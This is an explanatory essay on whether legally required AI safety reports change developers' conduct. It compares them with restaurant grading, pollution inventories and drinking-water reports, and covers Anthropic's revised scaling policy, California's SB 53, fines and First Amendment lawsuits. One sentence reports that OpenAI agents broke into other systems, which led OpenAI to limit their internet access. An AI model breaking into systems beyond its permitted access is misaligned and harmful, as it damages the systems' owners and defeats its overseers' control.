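Mandatory disclosure has improved companies' conduct in some industries and done little in others. It seems to work best when the information is simple, comparable and likely to reach people whose response can hurt the company. AI disclosures mostly lack these features. They have helped outsiders notice when developers change their promises, and they have given legislators material for new laws. But there is little evidence yet that a legally required report has made a developer handle a model more safely.

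### From a published fact to a changed decision

A disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if the information is accurate, somebody reads it, that reader is able to act on it, and the company responds. Suppose a developer reports that its model raised novices' success on a biology test from 20% to 35%. An insurer reads this and threatens to stop covering the developer unless it adds a filter, so the developer adds one. If the figure had been wrong, or nobody at the insurer had understood it, the developer would probably have left the model as it was.

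If each of the four steps had an independent 70% chance of succeeding, all four would succeed only 24% of the time (0.7^4). In practice the steps affect one another, since a company that expects careful readers has more reason to be accurate. A company may also fix a problem before publishing to avoid reporting a bad result. Outsiders can easily miss this benefit because the bad result never appears.

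| Who could act | What they could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Choose another model or demand better terms | A catastrophe would mostly hurt other people |
| Investors | Sell their shares or press managers to change course | They may care more about growth |
| Insurers | Charge more or refuse cover | They have few past losses from which to calculate a price |
| Courts | Hold a company to its published statements | Somebody has to sue, often after the harm |
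| Legislators and regulators | Investigate or write new rules | They are slow and short of experts |
| Staff | Object, resign or report a violation | They may lose their jobs, and the law protects only some of them |

Customers are probably the weakest check on catastrophic risk. A company choosing a chatbot for its call centre has little reason to pay more for a model that is slightly less likely to help a terrorist. Customers are a more useful check on problems that affect them directly, such as how often a model gets medical questions wrong.

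### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing a hygiene grade card after each inspection, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display the card in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that:

- the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%;
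- restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, although hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before;
- hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

Inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could cost an owner money. But fewer people were going to hospital, so the kitchens were presumably cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, dispute that result. The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illnesses with other digestive illnesses. In simplified form, the effect of grading is

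(change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) for foodborne illness − (change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) for other digestive illness.

This comparison is valid only if the differences would have stayed the same without grading. They probably wouldn't have, because a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years earlier. The original data began in 1995, so they missed the outbreak's peak and made its decline look like a benefit of the grades. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found almost the same "effect".

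In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) found that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. This could be because grading improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, though the outbreak is a simpler explanation. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warn that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. Their work therefore removes the evidence for a 20% fall, but doesn't prove that grading had no effect.

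Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Customers and restaurants seem to have responded to the cards, but it is much less certain that fewer people fell ill. Legislators had relied heavily on the illness figure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the original study, and officials or commentators cited the figure in 61% of the debates Ho and colleagues identified.

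Later evidence is mixed. Salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced letter grades, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), but something else in the city may have caused the fall. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York, so even a government inspector's grade can be inaccurate.

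### Pollution and drinking water

The US Toxics Release Inventory resembles AI disclosure because companies report on themselves and the people at risk are often not their customers. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a chemical leak killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The law didn't require them to release less, but reported releases fell by more than 40% over roughly the next decade.

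Investors seem to have been part of the reason companies cut their toxic emissions after the US began publishing them in the Toxics Release Inventory. James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the first release lost an average of about $4 million in stock market value that day. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

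But other environmental rules also became stricter in those years, so the reductions can't all be credited to disclosure. Companies may also have reported some reductions that never happened. When Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with data from government air monitors in 2006, the monitors didn't always show the large falls that companies had reported.

Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead's 2008 study of 517 Massachusetts water suppliers has a stronger design. From 1998, American suppliers had to produce yearly reports on drinking water quality, and those serving more than 10,000 people had to mail them to customers. Bennear and Olmstead estimated that the mailing requirement cut the larger suppliers' violations by 30 to 44%. Households can't usually switch to another water company, so the suppliers were probably responding to embarrassment or political pressure. This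 is encouraging for AI, where most of the people at risk can't punish a developer by switching to a competitor.

### Where disclosure failed

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" in 2011. They argue that people face far too many disclosures, don't read most of them, and often can't use the ones they read. For example, Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked people shopping for software online and found in 2014 that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement.

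The criticism that few people read disclosures applies most strongly to documents for ordinary consumers. A long system card can still be useful if ten specialists read it and one of them tells a journalist or regulator about a serious problem. Its usefulness then depends on those specialists having the time and a reason to read it.

Disclosure can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When the researchers disclosed this conflict to the guessers, those advisers exaggerated more, suggesting about $24 on average instead of about $20. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and earned less than they would have without the disclosure. The advisers may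 have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

Hospitals provide another example. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues, which concluded that public report cards on heart surgery reduced overall welfare because hospitals became more selective about their patients. Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better, but also by turning away the sickest patients.

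| | Restaurant grades | Toxics Release Inventory | AI transparency reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the information | A government inspector | The factory | The developer |
| Common measure | A score and a letter | The weight of each chemical | None |
| Where people see it | In the restaurant's window | In a public database and the press | On the developer's website |
| Who is at risk | Mostly customers | Mostly neighbours and workers | Mostly people with no say over the model |

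AI reports therefore have some of the weaknesses of the pollution inventory without its main strength, a number that anyone can compare across companies and years. A letter grade would probably not solve this. Leslie himself warned that a standard grade for health insurers would mean different things to different customers, and that insurers might try to raise their grades at the expense of better care (Stanford GSB (2005)). Banks, schools and biosecurity officials also need different things from a model.

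### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its implied commitment to pause training or deployment if it couldn't keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. This is the clearest test so far of how publishing a policy affects what a company does.

Anthropic (2026) said it eased its safety restrictions because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

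Because Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, outsiders could compare the versions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones. For example, its promise to protect model weights from hostile states had become a recommendation for the whole industry. The analysis also points out that the old pledge was never absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

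The change was visible, but no disclosure law prohibited it. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its duties under California's SB 53. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, the law would have allowed Anthropic to remove it as long as it published its reasons within 30 days. The law would only have prohibited Anthropic from breaking the pledge while it was still in the framework.

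A careful journalist could find a change in Anthropic's safety commitments, but had no power to reverse it. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned an earlier promise when it released Claude 4 Opus. The article later clarified that Anthropic's version history page didn't explicitly highlight the change, but linked to a marked-up copy that discussed it.

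Anthropic has replaced some of its commitments with more disclosure. It now publishes a list of goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a risk report every three to six months that can cover internal models. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive, partly because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. However, they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses most of the redactions. More information about risk is useful, but it is a poor substitute for a pause if safety requires one.

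### Corrections and new rules

The same policy offers some evidence that publication can improve safety. Anthropic says the original version pushed it to develop better filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that eventually did so. Anthropic's account of its own motives is hard to check, but the order of events is consistent with it. These companies all acted voluntarily, so their example doesn't show what a legal duty would achieve.

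Disclosures have had a clearer effect on lawmaking. Companies' published frameworks gave legislators in California and New York, and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice, a working example to copy. When critics claim that a requirement is impossible to meet, legislators can point to several companies that already meet it. *Trust but Verify* emphasises this effect, which may be the most important way for AI disclosure to work. It is also slow. SB 53 took effect more than two years after Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023.

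No public case yet seems to show a document required by SB 53 leading a developer to fix a model or delay a release. METR's criticism led Anthropic to revise a risk report, but METR had access that the public lacked. OpenAI restricted its agents' internet access after finding that they had broken into other systems, but the incidents were embarrassing enough internally that it might have done so even without disclosing them. The Midas Project used OpenAI's published promise to challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI defended its decision. SB 53 is less than a year old and many of its effects would be private, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that it doesn't work.

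Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems that testers find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). That would strengthen the last step, in which the company responds.

### How companies might respond badly

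Critics expect lawyers to turn mandatory reports into boilerplate, text so general that it could describe any company. Some of California's first training-data disclosures suggest they are right. But even vague rules can produce some information. American public companies have had to list their main risks in annual reports since 2005. Although many of those lists are repetitive, John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks disclosed more about them, and that investors used the information. Requiring specific figures, such as how many people took part in a test, would leave less room for boilerplate.

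A company might also test less so that it has less to report. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem with its old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

An optimistic argument from economics is that developers would disclose their safety results even without a mandate. Suppose five developers have scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a trusted safety test, and customers assume that any developer that stays silent has the average score of the silent group. That average is 60 at first, so the developers with 80 and 100 publish. The remaining three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes, followed by the one with 40. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and customers can guess that its score is low.

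Jin and Leslie note that this "unravelling" requires information that anyone can verify at no cost. It also fails if a silent developer might not have run the test, because silence then no longer proves a bad score. The best remedy is to make developers run certain tests, or at least say which they skipped.

Binding frameworks also give companies a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their commitments without disclosing more. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would limit how far companies could weaken them. Letting companies publish ambitious goals separately from their binding commitments may also help, as long as readers can tell the two apart.

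Compliance cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws mainly cover. In a hypothetical example, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue that needed ten full-time staff at $400,000 each would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8% of its revenue. The same team would be a serious burden for a start-up with $10 million in revenue, which is a good reason to give small companies fewer duties. Governments also have to pay for checking compliance. According to Ho and colleagues, New York City allocated $3.2 million to restaurant grading, increasing its food safety budget by about 19%.

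The danger of false reassurance is harder to dismiss. A customer may see a long safety report and assume that a regulator has approved the model, when nobody in government has read the report. The coin experiment also suggests that warning people about a biased source doesn't make them distrust it enough. It would help a little to state plainly at the top of the report that the developer wrote it and no official approved it. An independent audit would help more, though a weak one could also falsely reassure people.

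### What a fine is worth

California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The table compares that fine with the FRONTIER Act's proposed daily fines and the EU's maximum, as shares of yearly revenue.

| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation ($1 million) | 0.2% | 0.005% |
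| FRONTIER Act, 90 days ($90 million) | 18% | 0.45% |
| EU, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |

Suppose a model brings in a fifth of the smaller company's revenue, and honestly reporting a bad test result would delay its release by a month, costing about $8.3 million in sales. The fine in California for publishing a false result instead would be $1 million. If the company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $100,000. A company that cared only about money would lie, even if it were certain to be caught.

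If each day the false report stayed online counted as a separate violation, the expected fine under the federal bill would be $9 million, just enough to make honesty cheaper than lying. If the chance of detection fell to 5%, the expected fine would be $4.5 million, and lying would be cheaper again. Better checking can therefore deter as much as a larger fine. Real companies also fear lawsuits, resignations and bad publicity, so even a small fine can have some effect if it comes with a public finding that the company lied.

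Fines set as a percentage of revenue work better than fixed fines for the largest developers, but no fine will do much to prevent vague reports that comply with the law.

### The free-speech objection

A court could also block a disclosure law before it has any effect. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that a law's chances of surviving a challenge depend heavily on which of three tests a judge applies.

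| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what somebody says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is rarely possible |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

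A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and what they did about such content. X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, challenged the law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith applied the strictest test and wrote for a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that these parts of the law were probably unconstitutional.

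California argued that it only wanted transparency about a product. The panel replied that the important question was "transparency into what?" It thought deciding what counts as hate speech or misinformation meant taking a position on a political dispute, so the reports were not commercial speech. The state had less intrusive options, such as asking whether a company moderated certain categories of content without making it define them. The panel did not decide whether California could require companies to describe how they enforce their rules in general.

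Another Ninth Circuit ruling, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, came a few weeks earlier and is more relevant to AI safety because it concerned risk reports. California had required online services to assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content. According to AEI, an American think tank, the court objected that this requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State".

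xAI is now using the First Amendment against AB 2013, California's law on training data. It sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, also argues that the law is too vague and destroys the value of its trade secrets. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

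On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his ruling. He found that the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models, for example by whether they were trained on medical data. He also found nothing in the law intended to control models' output.

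Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test, even though he was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial. He said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law demanded more than necessary. The practical effect of disclosure therefore matters legally too. If companies publish summaries too vague to use, they may strengthen the argument that the state had no good reason to demand them.

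The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). AB 2013 remains in force. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which often defends free speech against the government, supports the law. In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that the public needs more information about AI systems and that laws like AB 2013 can break developers' monopoly on it.

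A narrow ruling for xAI might affect only training data disclosure, but a broad one could threaten the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win but warns that repeated requests for injunctions could pause disclosure laws unpredictably while models become more capable.

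SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to the trade-secret argument, because it lets developers redact trade secrets. Its weak point is probably the summary of catastrophic risk, because whether a model poses such a risk, as California defines it, is partly a judgement, unlike a release date or a test score. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger, and experts also disagree about the dangers of AI. In SB 53's favour, it lets each developer reach its own conclusion, and whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is not a matter of contested political opinion.

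Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A law that required companies to report how many novices took a biology test, and how many succeeded with and without the model, would be easier to defend than one that required them to say whether the model was dangerous. Auditors could also check the answers more easily.
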